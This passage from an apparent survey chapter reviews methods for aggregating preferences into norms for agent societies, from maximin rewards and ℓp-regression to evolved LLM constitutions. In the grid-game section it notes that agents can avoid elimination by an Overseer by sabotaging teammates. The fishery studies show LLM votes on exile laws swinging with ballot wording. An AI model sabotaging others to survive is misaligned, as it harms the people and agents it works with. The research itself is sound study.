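The sum now selects Y instead of X, and maximin selects X, the norm Gita likes least, instead of Y. Z still has the highest product because the change multiplied all three products by ten.

The new numbers may be right if noise causes Gita severe pain. But if she answered on a scale of 0 to 100 while the others used 0 to 10, the norm has changed for no good reason. We can't tell which is true from her ranking, because she puts Y first, Z second and X last in both tables. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison of utility.

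Each rule requires different information. To use the sum, a designer has to know that one point means as much to Gita as to Eva. Maximin requires comparing people's levels, for example whether Gita at 4 is worse off than Finn at 6. The product requires neither comparison, but it needs a meaningful zero for each person. If Gita's original numbers were all 10 higher, X would have the highest product (792, compared with 588 for Z and 375 for Y). In bargaining theory, zero is usually what a person gets if there is no agreement, which in the nursing home would depend on what the robot does by default.

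Designers can also rescale everyone's answers before combining them. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes each stakeholder's preferences as a list of weights, scales all the lists to the same length (the square root of the sum of squares) and averages them. Scaling the residents' utilities this way removes the factor of ten and gives Z the highest sum. Setting each person's worst norm to 0 and their best to 1 also removes the factor, but gives X the highest sum. Both methods seem to treat people equally, but they would erase the difference even if Gita really were in pain.

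Some methods estimate people's satisfaction instead of asking them for numbers. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) estimates how satisfied each person would be with a proposed statement from how predictable a language model finds it, given that person's opinion. It then scores the statement by the estimate for the least satisfied person. This puts everyone on one scale, but equal predictability may not mean equal satisfaction. For example, someone with an unusual way of writing could look dissatisfied with every statement.

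The economist Kenneth Arrow's often-cited theorem concerns rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. No such rule can handle every possible set of rankings and also meet three modest conditions: it respects unanimous preferences, its ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two, and no single person always decides. This doesn't make every choice among X, Y and Z arbitrary. The theorem applies when rankings are all the designer has, and rankings leave out how much each person gains or loses. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) points to Amartya Sen's extension of Arrow's framework, which allows for numerical utilities and comparisons between people. A designer who uses such comparisons has to justify them.

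### Maximin as part of an agent's reward

Comparing stakeholders is easier when they are simulated agents with the same needs. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) present RAWL·E, a method named after John Rawls, the philosopher who advanced the maximin principle. They worry that agents learning norms by watching others, like the newcomers in the orchard, will copy unjust norms along with just ones. A RAWL·E agent instead gets a reward for helping whoever is worst off.

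In the simulations, four agents collect berries on a small grid. At each step, an agent can move, eat a berry or throw one to somebody else. Its well-being is the number of days it could survive on its current health and the berries it carries, and everyone can see everyone's well-being. After an agent acts, it compares the lowest well-being in the group before and after:

- F = +0.4 if the lowest well-being rose
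- F = 0 if it stayed the same
- F = −0.4 if it fell

The agent adds F to its ordinary reward and learns from the total. Woodgate and colleagues call F a self-directed sanction and compare it to guilt or to the happiness people feel when they help others.

The description of the experiment gives a slightly different rule, in which the agent loses 0.4 only if it could have raised the minimum and didn't. Every agent loses health at every step, so under the first rule an agent with nothing to give could still lose reward when its neighbour gets hungrier.

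Suppose an agent has a berry and its neighbour is the worst off. An agent in the comparison group earns 1 for eating the berry and 0.5 for throwing it to the neighbour, so it eats. A RAWL·E agent earns 0.8 for eating but loses 0.4 for passing up a chance to help, for a total of 0.4. Throwing earns it 0.5 plus an ethical bonus of 0.4, for a total of 0.9, so it throws. If the environment didn't already reward throwing, both actions would earn 0.4, and the ethical bonus alone would give the agent no immediate reason to share rather than eat.

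The two simulations create inequality in different ways. In the "capabilities" harvest, short agents can see only berries on the ground and tall agents only those in trees. In the "allotment" harvest, each agent can pick only in its own plot, and some plots have more berries than others. The table shows averages for the allotment harvest over 2,000 runs of up to 50 steps each. The effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between the averages divided by the pooled standard deviation.

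| Allotment harvest | Ordinary agents | RAWL·E agents | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 | 0.64 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 | 3.09 |
| Inequality of well-being (Gini index) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.58 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 | 0.14 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 | 0.27 |
| Steps survived | 47.36 | 48.19 | 0.11 |

The Gini index is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one agent has everything. RAWL·E halved the index and raised the lowest well-being by about 50%. The differences in berries eaten were not statistically significant, and the gain in survival was statistically significant but negligible in size. Results in the capabilities harvest went in the same direction but were weaker, perhaps because the agents there got in each other's way.

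One of the published settings is probably a misprint. The main text gives agents a starting health of 5.0 and a loss of 0.01 per step, so no agent could starve within 50 steps, yet the average run ended before step 50.

The agents also developed norms. Each agent records its behaviour as if-then rules, such as "if my health is high, I have some berries and a neighbour is doing badly, throw". With the usual 90% threshold, a rule becomes a norm in a group of four only when all four agents have it. RAWL·E societies used sharing norms more often. Woodgate and colleagues report that these norms had higher "fitness", but the bonus raises fitness directly, because fitness depends on the reward a rule brings.

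Total well-being rose along with the minimum, so the experiment doesn't test the hard case in which helping the worst-off person makes others lose more than that person gains. It also lacks a society whose agents get a bonus for raising the total. Such agents might also have learned to share, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement is due to maximin in particular.

The designers chose the weight of 0.4, and a different weight would change the balance between self-interest and the minimum. The bonus also ignores the size of the improvement. An agent gets the same bonus for adding one day to the worst-off agent's life as for adding ten. If two agents are tied for worst-off, helping only one of them doesn't raise the minimum.

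### From the majority to the extremes

When people can say what they want on a numerical scale, a designer can look for the point closest to all of them. Lera-Leri and colleagues use a measure of closeness with an adjustable parameter p. For a single number, they choose the consensus r that minimises

U_p = [ Σ w_i |r_i − r|^p ]^(1/p)

Here r_i is what person i wants and w_i is that person's weight. With a larger p, large disagreements count for more. For a ranking or a table of judgements, the sum also runs over every entry. This is a form of ℓp-regression, a standard problem that can be solved efficiently.

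Suppose five residents want 0, 0, 1, 2 and 10 hours of music a day, and each has a weight of 1.

| p | Consensus (hours) | Sum of distances | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (the median) | 12 | 9 |
| 2 | 2.6 (the average) | 14.8 | 7.4 |
| ∞ | 5 (halfway between the extremes) | 22 | 5 |

Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian and p = ∞ egalitarian. Both labels fit only if distance measures harm equally well for everyone, so that a resident who gets an hour too many suffers as much as one who gets an hour too few. The egalitarian result also depends entirely on the two most extreme answers. If the music lover claims to want 20 hours, the midpoint becomes 10, which is what that resident actually wants. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (2021) warns that it isn't easy to be egalitarian while discouraging people from misstating what they want.

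Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, applied the method to 795 participants in the energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân. They combined rankings of five values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. At p = 1, cost-effectiveness and nature tied for first place, and the other three tied behind them. At p = 2, cost-effectiveness came first and nature second. At p = ∞, the most egalitarian setting, all five tied with an average position of 3, which gave the municipality no guidance.

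They also combined tables showing which values each resident considered relevant to each of six policies. Only intermediate values of p preserved any differences between the links from values to policies. At p = 1, the consensus was that no value was relevant to any policy, because no link had majority support. The most popular link, between leadership and a policy of letting the municipality take charge, had 45%. At p = ∞, every entry was 0.5, because at least one resident had made each link and at least one hadn't.

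The residents divided 100 points among the policies and explained their choices, and researchers identified the values in the explanations. A program then estimated each person's ranking of the values, partly by adding up the points they had given to the policies that each value supported. Because the residents never ranked the values themselves, an error in that program could affect the consensus as much as the choice of p.

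In a second test, Lera-Leri and colleagues treated 34 European countries as the members of the society, using data from the European Values Study, a large survey. They measured each country's preference for "religiosity" by the share of people who considered religion important, and counted everyone else as preferring "permissiveness". The table shows the consensus share for religiosity.

| p | Equal weight per country | Weight by population |
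|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

With population weights, permissiveness comes first at p = 2 and religiosity at p = 3. At p = ∞ the weights have no effect, because the method effectively multiplies each disagreement by w^(1/p), which approaches 1 for any positive weight as p grows. The result, 0.58, is the midpoint between Georgia (0.94) and the Czech Republic (0.22). Germany, at 0.36, doesn't affect it, however large its population.

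The decision-maker chooses both the weights and p, and no value of p has a fixed moral meaning. In the Dutch data, p = 3 was roughly halfway between the utilitarian and egalitarian results, while in the European data the halfway point was between 2 and 3. Lera-Leri and colleagues therefore advise decision-makers to plot the results for their own data before choosing. This is practical, but it lets them pick whichever p gives the answer they already wanted. *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (2025) has a similar adjustable rule but requires a facilitator to fix it in advance, which is probably the better safeguard.

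People who don't take part get no weight, whatever the decision-maker chooses. Abia and colleagues note that Paris's participatory budget, in which residents vote on how to spend public money, drew about 6.5% of the population in 2023. They suggest correcting for this by using a value system that represents the whole society.

### Several groups, each with its own agreement

The method of Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues gives each group of like-minded people its own agreement. It adds up utilities within each group, so it still has to compare one member's utility with another's.

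For each judgement, a member's utility is

u = −[(x − x_i) / (1 − ω_i)]²

where x is the group's score, x_i is the member's own score and ω_i is how much weight the member gives to the value in question. Utility falls faster for people who care more about that value.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate this with four friends choosing how to travel. They rate the safety of a private car at 7, 3, 3 and 1 out of 7, and give safety weights of 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. If all four form one group, the score with the highest total utility is about 3.1, compared with an ordinary average of 3.5. The second friend counts four times as much as the first, because (0.8 / 0.4)² = 4. With a weight of 0.9, that friend would count 64 times as much. People therefore partly set their own influence, and someone who claims to care almost only about safety can nearly determine the group's safety score.

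The result also depends on how utility is defined. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues use squared distances, so maximising total utility produces a weighted average. Lera-Leri and colleagues use unsquared distances for their utilitarian rule, which produces a median. For the five residents who disagreed about music, maximising total utility could therefore give either 2.6 hours or one hour.

In the Dutch data, the egalitarian version of ℓp-regression kept every resident's utility for the table of values and policies between −12.33 and −8. Nobody did extremely badly, but most residents did better with separate agreements. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because it uses the utility that only the new method is designed to maximise.

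Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues also used the European Values Study, with 36 countries. The strictest limits on concessions produced 11 groups, the next strictest produced two, and the loosest produced one. In the two-group result, one group contained mostly Eastern European countries, along with Italy and Portugal, and the other contained mostly Western European countries. The table compares their agreements with the single consensus that Lera-Leri and colleagues found for 34 countries at p = 2, with equal weights. Ratings run from −1 to 1.

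| Judgement | More religious group | More permissive group | Single consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex parents, religious people's view | −0.62 | 0.11 | −0.22 |
| Same-sex parents, non-religious people's view | −0.38 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Divorce, religious people's view | −0.37 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Divorce, non-religious people's view | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.32 |

At one point Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues attribute the higher ratings to the more religious group. This must be a slip, because in the country data that Lera-Leri and colleagues publish, Georgia is the most religious country listed and has the lowest ratings, while Denmark is among the least religious and has some of the highest.

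The single consensus is far from both groups on most rows, which is a good argument for separate agreements. But the members of each group here are whole countries, so the method can't protect minorities inside them. For example, a Georgian who approves of divorce still ends up with the more religious group's agreement.

Another way to find groups is to ask people to compare behaviours. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, use data on which of two courses of action each person prefers overall and which better serves each value. Their algorithm learns a set of weights and a matching policy for each group. They judge a grouping by how accurately it predicts its members' preferences and by how much the groups differ, which discourages splitting people into many similar groups.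 The method assumes near-consensus about what each value means, so it would work poorly for disputes like the one about guns and security.

### What a Pareto front leaves undecided

Separate agreements don't help with a tax system, because each group's taxes affect what the others receive. One response is to put off choosing between groups and first eliminate the dominated norms. A norm is dominated if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The remaining norms form the Pareto front.

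In the nursing home, the Pareto front would exclude a norm with utilities of 6, 5 and 3, because Z is better for all three residents. But it would include X, Y and Z, since switching from any one of them to another makes somebody worse off. The Pareto front therefore can't be used to choose between the sum, maximin and the product.

Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani, in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (2023), built a program called NOVA that searches for such a front. They tested it on a simulated society of 200 citizens in five wealth groups. The norms are numbers: a tax rate and a share of the redistributed money for each group, the probability of catching tax evaders, and the fine. The designers gave each party an objective:

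- The government wants equality of wealth.
- Group 1, the poorest, wants a low tax rate for itself.
- Group 3 wants "fairness", which here means that as many evaders as possible belong to the poorest group.
- Group 4 wants to gain as much as possible from redistribution.
- Group 5, the richest, wants the largest possible share of total wealth.

Group 2 has no objective, because the designers wanted to see how the other groups' values would affect citizens without any.

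NOVA uses evolutionary search. It starts with random sets of norms, simulates their effects, keeps the better sets, and combines and alters them to make new ones. After 500 generations, it returns the best trade-offs it has found. These only approximate the true front, which is the set of best possible trade-offs, and the quality of the approximation depends on the algorithm. Riad and colleagues scored four algorithms by how much of the space of possible outcomes their fronts dominated. With two objectives, MOMBI2 averaged only 0.03, compared with 0.90 for the best algorithm, but with five objectives it did about as well as the best.

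Each citizen then randomly picks a norm to prioritise and votes for the solution with the highest number for that norm. If the norm differs by wealth group, the citizen uses the number for their own group. Taken literally, this means a citizen who picks taxation votes for the highest tax on their own group. The votes also ignore the objectives that the search has just optimised. The designers therefore supply the utilities as formulas, and chance largely decides which trade-off wins.

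With equality and fairness as the only objectives, one chosen solution from NOVA scored 0.86 on equality and 0.80 on fairness. An earlier study by Montes and Sierra, which optimised one value at a time, reached 0.95 on equality with 0 on fairness, or 0.93 on fairness with 0.59 on equality. NOVA's solution is more balanced, but it appears to break the simulation's own rules. It catches 92% of evaders, although the limit is 50%, and its redistribution shares add up to 276%. The program may rescale the shares before using them, but that wouldn't explain the catch rate. The earlier study's solutions stay within the limit, so the scores are not directly comparable.

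The winning solution with all five objectives has the same problems, with a catch rate of 96% and shares that add up to 372%. It taxes the poorest group at 71%, the highest rate, although that group's only objective was a low tax rate. A solution can be this bad for one group and still be on the front, as long as every alternative is worse on some other objective. Group 2 pays the lowest tax rate, 12%, but has by far the smallest redistribution share. Since it has no objective, making its members much poorer would not have counted as a loss in the search.

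## Should agents write their own rules or receive them from an optimiser?

NOVA's norms are numbers, such as tax rates. Agents built on language models can also follow rules in ordinary language. Researchers call a set of such rules a constitution if every agent in a society receives it. An optimiser can search for a good constitution in simulation, or the agents can write one themselves. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared these two approaches in three games. The optimiser's rules did better in two of them, but when the payoffs in one of those two games changed, the optimiser's rules did worse than having no rules.

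### Persuasion in a simulated café

An early architecture for norms in ordinary language needed neither a vote nor an optimiser. Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, placed ten agents in Smallville, a simulated town, and gave them conflicting preferences about smoking, noise and tipping. Three of the agents were norm entrepreneurs, which start with norms of their own and try to persuade others to adopt them. The other seven start with none. The architecture, CRSEC, takes its name from its four modules:

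1. **Creation and Representation.** A language model writes each entrepreneur's norms to suit its character. The program stores each norm as a sentence, with a score for its importance and a label for whether it concerns what people usually do or what they ought to do.
2. **Spreading.** An agent that sees someone act against its norms may start a conversation. Entrepreneurs always do, while for the others it depends on their personality. Agents then look for norms in what they have heard and seen.
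3. **Evaluation.** Before accepting a norm, an agent checks that it matches the conversation it came from, has the right label, and neither repeats nor contradicts a norm the agent already holds. From time to time, the agent merges related norms into a more general one.
4. **Compliance.** Prompts remind the agent of its norms when it plans its day and again when it acts.

Carlos, an agent who likes to smoke wherever he pleases, lights a cigarette in the café at 9:00 a.m. Another agent tells him about the harm smoking does, and he apologises and puts it out. Twelve minutes later he is smoking again, and an entrepreneur tells him that the café strictly forbids it. By 9:17 he has accepted the norm, and the next day he reminds someone else of it.

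In all five runs, every agent had accepted and was following the norms against indoor smoking and loud talking by the end of the second day. Tipping after meals also became a norm each time, but more slowly.

The starting conditions made this likely. All three entrepreneurs opposed smoking and noise, and nobody campaigned for the other side. The evaluation module compares a new norm only with norms the agent has already stored. Carlos's love of smoking is part of his character description, so it doesn't count as a contradiction. On tipping, the ten agents were evenly split, but two of the three entrepreneurs were in favour. Ren and colleagues credit the entrepreneurs with the result, but they didn't test a town where most of the entrepreneurs opposed tipping. Their main results also don't include a town without CRSEC, so some of these norms might have spread through ordinary conversation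 even without it. The models' training data surely included a lot of text about smoking bans.

A self-contained simulation like this can show that a mechanism is sufficient to spread a norm under the conditions its designers chose, but not how often those conditions hold elsewhere or whether the norm should have spread. Thirty human evaluators gave the architecture an average of 5.63 out of 7, but they were judging only whether each step made sense given its input.

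### Evolving a constitution

*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) uses an optimiser to write the rules. Each rule in the constitutions has a name, some guidance and a priority. When several rules apply, agents are meant to follow the one with the highest priority.

They tested the constitutions in a game for six agents on a 6 by 6 grid, where each agent sees only the cells around it. One team of three must deposit 150 units of wood, and the other must deposit 120 units of stone and 30 gems. Agents can also attack and steal. Every ten turns, a program called the Overseer eliminates the agent that has deposited least, so at most two are left after 40 turns. An agent can therefore save itself by sabotaging a teammate.

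The optimiser tries to maximise a "stability score":

S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C)

P is how much of the two projects the teams complete on average, V is the share of agents still alive at the end, and C measures attacks and thefts. With two survivors out of six, the highest possible score is 0.6.

The search runs as follows:

1. Start three separate populations, called islands, from a constitution that tells agents to sabotage their rivals and hoard resources.
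2. On each island, pick a parent constitution, usually one with a high score.
3. Show a language model the parent's rules, score, productivity and conflict rate, and have it write an improved version.
4. Run two simulations with the new rules and average the scores.
5. Keep the new constitution if it beats the stored one most like it, or if the island has nothing like it.
6. Every five iterations, copy the best fifth of each island's constitutions to the next island.

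After 30 iterations, the program returns the constitution with the highest score. In the best search, the score reached 0.25 at iteration 11, 0.52 at iteration 18 and 0.58 at iteration 23. Several islands should keep the search from settling on a mediocre idea. Three searches with a single island ended at 0.26, 0.36 and 0.54, and the worst got stuck on rules that made agents broadcast every turn. Two searches with three islands reached 0.53 and 0.58. This is encouraging, but five searches are too few to show that using several islands helps.

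The winning constitution has seven rules, in order of priority:

1. If you are carrying something your team needs, deposit it immediately.
2. Keep your deposits above those of your lowest teammate, so that the Overseer doesn't eliminate you.
3. If you are carrying nothing useful and are standing on a needed resource, gather it.
4. Move towards whatever your team is shortest of, but not to a cell where a teammate is already heading.
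5. Give any surplus to nearby teammates.
6. Broadcast a message only if you find a cell with at least two needed units.
7. Don't attack or steal unless someone has attacked you this turn.

Kumar and colleagues compared it with three other constitutions, running each ten times. They wrote one to be adversarial and based another on the principles "be helpful", "be harmless" and "be honest". Claude 4.5 Opus wrote the third. "Social actions" in the table are messages and gifts.

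| Constitution | Score | Project completion | Social actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.000 | 26% | 10.2% |
| Helpful, harmless, honest | 0.249 | 30% | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude | 0.332 | 51% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0.9% |

Agents told to be helpful and honest spent most of their turns announcing what they were about to do. Agents under the evolved rules could predict one another's behaviour and got on with the work. But each agent could take only one action per turn, so sending a message meant not gathering that turn. In a society where messages took almost no time away from gathering, a rule against them would help much less.

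The comparison doesn't show that an optimiser writes better rules than people. The only cooperative constitution written by people consists of three general principles, and nobody tested rules that a person had written for this game after watching it a few times. Claude had one attempt and no feedback. Kumar and colleagues write that it had access to the objective, but the prompt they publish omits the score formula. The prompt also limits agents to carrying one resource at a time, a limit missing from the paper's description of the game.

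The 91% can't be right if the game worked as described. Because the Overseer eliminates agents, the six have at most 180 turns between them. At one unit per turn, they could collect at most 180 of the 300 units, even if they never moved or deposited anything. The program probably let them gather faster. The ranking of the constitutions may well be correct, but another team would struggle to reproduce it from the paper.

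### What the score leaves out

Kumar and colleagues varied the weights in their score and found that the ranking didn't change. This offers only limited reassurance, because the evolved constitution did at least as well as the others on all three parts of the score, so any positive weights would have put it first. The score depends much more on what its designers chose to measure than on how they weighted it.

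Survival, for example, makes almost no difference to the scores, which vary mainly with productivity. The Overseer leaves two agents alive in every society except the adversarial one, so V adds 0.1 to each score. Designers who cared about how evenly agents shared the work, or whether agents told the truth, would need a different measure. Choosing one raises the same disputes as combining people's utilities.

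Niranjani and colleagues used the same score in a longer, 80-turn version of the grid game. The Overseer still removes an agent every ten turns, so all six should be gone by turn 60, and the published survival rate is zero in every run. The evolved constitution still scored highest, at 0.46, so a society can score fairly high on stability even when none of its agents survive.

Many tasks have no obvious score. Anagnou and Salge give the example of a purchasing agent that is told to get a good deal but also tries to help the supplier's agent. An optimiser couldn't improve the rules for such an agent until somebody decided how much helpfulness is worth in money. Agents writing their own rules can start without a score, although they still need some idea of what the rules are for.

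### Agents' own rules against evolved ones

In the direct comparison, GPT-OSS-120B ran all the agents and the optimiser. Besides the longer grid game, Niranjani and colleagues used a public goods game and a trading game, each lasting 40 turns. In the public goods game, each player gets 10 tokens a round and decides how many to put in a pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally. A player can also spend a token to take 3 from another player. In the trading game, agents barter to collect what they need, without knowing one another's goals.

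Some societies had no constitution, some received an evolved one, and the rest started with a blank one. Every ten turns, each agent in this last group could propose up to two amendments, which needed a majority vote to pass. There were ten runs for each combination of game and method, or 90 in total.

| Average stability score | No constitution | Agents' own rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
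| Grid game | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Public goods | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Trading | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Evolved rules clearly performed best in the first two games. The agents' own rules were significantly better than no rules only in the public goods game. In the trading game, no differences were significant. Niranjani and colleagues think this is because a good trade depends on what both sides privately need, so a general rule adds little to judging each offer separately. The optimiser's trading rules were accordingly vague, such as accepting an offer of something you need if you can afford it.

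The comparison favours evolution. The evolved constitution had been refined over 30 iterations of the same game and applied from the first turn, whereas the other societies spent their first ten turns without rules. Niranjani and colleagues call the agents' method deliberation, but they had switched off the debate stage, so agents proposed amendments and voted without discussing them. Discussion might have improved the rules, or it might only have made them longer.

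The evolved rules for the public goods game are short. They require each player to contribute all 10 tokens every round, announce that they will, and spend one token to punish a player who contributed less in the last round. The best set that agents wrote for themselves requires contributions of between 1% and 10% of a player's wealth. It also calls for redistributing 5% of the common wealth when inequality passes a threshold and paying emergency relief to the poorest, but the simulation had no way to carry out these transfers.

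### Why didn't the agents adopt costly punishment?

Niranjani and colleagues report that in the 30 runs where agents wrote their own rules, no agent ever proposed costly punishment, in which one agent gives up some of its own payoff to reduce another's. They argue that a self-governing group is reluctant to punish its own members, and that this reluctance doesn't constrain an optimiser.

Their own data count against this explanation, because 29 of the 30 sets of rules include penalties for members, such as a 10% cut in resources for those who contribute too little. The agents were willing to punish, but they expected an authority to do it, and none existed.

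The prompts may explain why. The optimiser's prompt for the public goods game lists the punish action and what it does, along with the score formula. The published prompt for proposing amendments includes neither, nor a warning that nobody will enforce the agents' rules. The agents had seen the punish action while playing the public goods game, but the other two games have no such action, so only ten of the 30 runs are relevant here.

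The models' training is another possible cause, since developers train them to be helpful and to avoid harm. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents spend tokens to reward or punish others. In the human experiment they copied, people punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded. The ratio was 0.06 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.05 for DeepSeek-V3 and zero for GPT-4o. These three nearly always joined the group that allowed rewards and punishments, and then almost always rewarded. Some reasoning models punished more, up to a ratio of 0.88. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, models with instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, opened with larger contributions than the same models without it. This shows that training can make models more generous, but not that it makes them less punitive.

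Training can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-OSS-120B wrote the punishment rule when it was the optimiser. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents using other models that even punished those who failed to punish. These agents had set levels of vengefulness and boldness, and developed such metanorms through dialogue.

The agents also had a selfish reason to leave punishment to others. *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (2014) points out that a system of sanctions is a public good, so everyone would prefer that others contribute to it. The incentive is stronger in this game because the Overseer eliminates the poorest player and punishing uses up the punisher's tokens. The optimiser doesn't play, so it has no such incentive.

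The table that supports the claim about costly punishment covers only the rules that agents adopted, so it doesn't show whether agents failed to propose harsh rules or voted them down. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), Rehm had five agents share a fishery and write laws as short computer programs. The instructions listed removing a member among the things a law could do. About 17% of the agents' 2,171 proposals would have exiled someone immediately, but only 1.6% of these exile proposals passed. Exile isn't costly punishment, since those who vote for it give up nothing. Still, the result suggests that agents will draft severe rules if they know the option exists.

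The difference between the two prompts therefore seems the most likely explanation, with training making the agents think of gentler ideas first. An easy test would be to give the agents the optimiser's list of actions before they propose rules.

Punishment may not be why the evolved rules worked. Agents under these rules scored 0.472, almost the 0.475 they would get if everyone always contributed everything, so there was hardly anyone to punish. The threat of punishment may have made them contribute, but the instruction to contribute 10 tokens may have been enough by itself, and nobody tested the constitution without its punishment rule.

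### When the game changes

Niranjani and colleagues then changed the multiplier in the public goods game without changing the evolved rules, and ran another 90 simulations.

| Multiplier | No constitution | Agents' own rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

At a multiplier of 0.75, the pool destroys a quarter of what players contribute, so the best rule is to contribute nothing. The evolved constitution still requires everyone to contribute everything, and it falls from first place to last. This is overfitting, where a solution fits its training conditions too closely to work in others. The optimiser was trained on only one multiplier, so nothing in its training favoured adding a condition such as "if the pool makes a profit".

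Under the evolved rules, a player's income falls from 15 tokens a round to 7.5, but the score hardly changes because it measures wealth relative to what full contribution would bring. The other societies score higher at 0.75 mainly because full contribution would bring less at that value.

Niranjani and colleagues conclude that the agents' own rules keep up with incentives, since the agents can see the multiplier and amend their rules. The results at a multiplier of 1 cast some doubt on this. A token in the pool is then worth one token, so total wealth should be the same whatever anyone contributes. Yet the societies without a constitution ended up about 13% below that level, and those with their own rules about 2.5% below it. Punishment is the obvious explanation for the lost wealth, although the tables show no spending on it in any run. Missed moves could also have contributed. If agents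 were punishing one another and the program didn't record it, their own rules may have helped by reducing punishment rather than by keeping up with incentives.

Designers can reduce overfitting by varying the simulation while they search. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) recommends this kind of stress test for all simulations with language models, because details such as who moves first or who can talk to whom can change the outcome even when the agents' preferences stay the same. An optimiser run on several multipliers would probably find a conditional rule, but it would still not account for changes that its designers hadn't thought to simulate.

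### Whose consent counts?

Rules that agents write themselves seem more legitimate, because the agents who have to obey them have agreed to them, and they can also work. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, had agents vote on a norm for a shared fishery. Groups that could vote but couldn't learn from one another's success lasted 27 rounds on average, compared with 16 for groups that could do neither. In Rehm's fishery, when fish were plentiful, making laws raised the share of groups in which nobody starved from 52.5% to 75%, but the increase wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. Laws made almost no difference when there were too few fish for everyone.

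A vote among language models is weak evidence of consent, however, because whoever writes the ballot has much influence over the result. Rehm put several versions of one exile law to many votes. The version that removed an agent immediately, with the victim's name in the preview, won 8% approval. Delaying the removal to a later round, so that the preview showed no victim, raised approval to 55%, but this fell to 33% when the ballot also named the future victim. In a related test where fish were scarce, 91% of agents accepted their own removal after one sentence about duty to the community was added, compared with 2.5% when the sentence was about self-interest.

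The voters in these experiments are also copies of one model. Gupta and colleagues found that models from the same company tended to produce similar norms, and that the company mattered more than whether the agents started out selfish or altruistic. When six copies agree, their votes may be closer to one opinion than to six. The vote would mean more if each agent represented a different person and voted as that person wished, but none of these studies set up their agents this way.

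By default, nobody has consented to an evolved constitution, but people can read it before any agent uses it. Seven short rules are easy to check, and a nursing home could show them to its residents and remove any that the residents dislike. Rules that agents write themselves would be harder to review, because the guidance is five to ten times as long and can change every few turns.

The case for an optimiser is strongest where the task is stable and easy to measure, and the simulation resembles it closely. Warehouse robots are a good example, since people agree on what counts as a collision. The optimiser can try out bad rules in simulation, and the result is a short list of instructions that agents follow consistently. Scores varied much less from run to run in the evolved societies than in the societies that wrote their own rules.

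Self-government is more attractive when conditions change faster than a designer can run new searches, or when people can't agree on what score to optimise. It also lets members block a rule that would sacrifice them. In the fishery with too few fish, all 32 proposed exile laws took effect when Rehm let a single agent make the laws, but only 5 of 147 did under majority vote. This protection can be fatal to a group that can't feed everyone, but many people would want it anyway.

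Niranjani and colleagues suggest combining the two by giving agents an evolved constitution that they can later amend. Nobody has tested this yet. A first trial could start a society on the evolved public goods rules, with the multiplier at 0.75, and measure how long the agents take to repeal the rule that makes them contribute everything.
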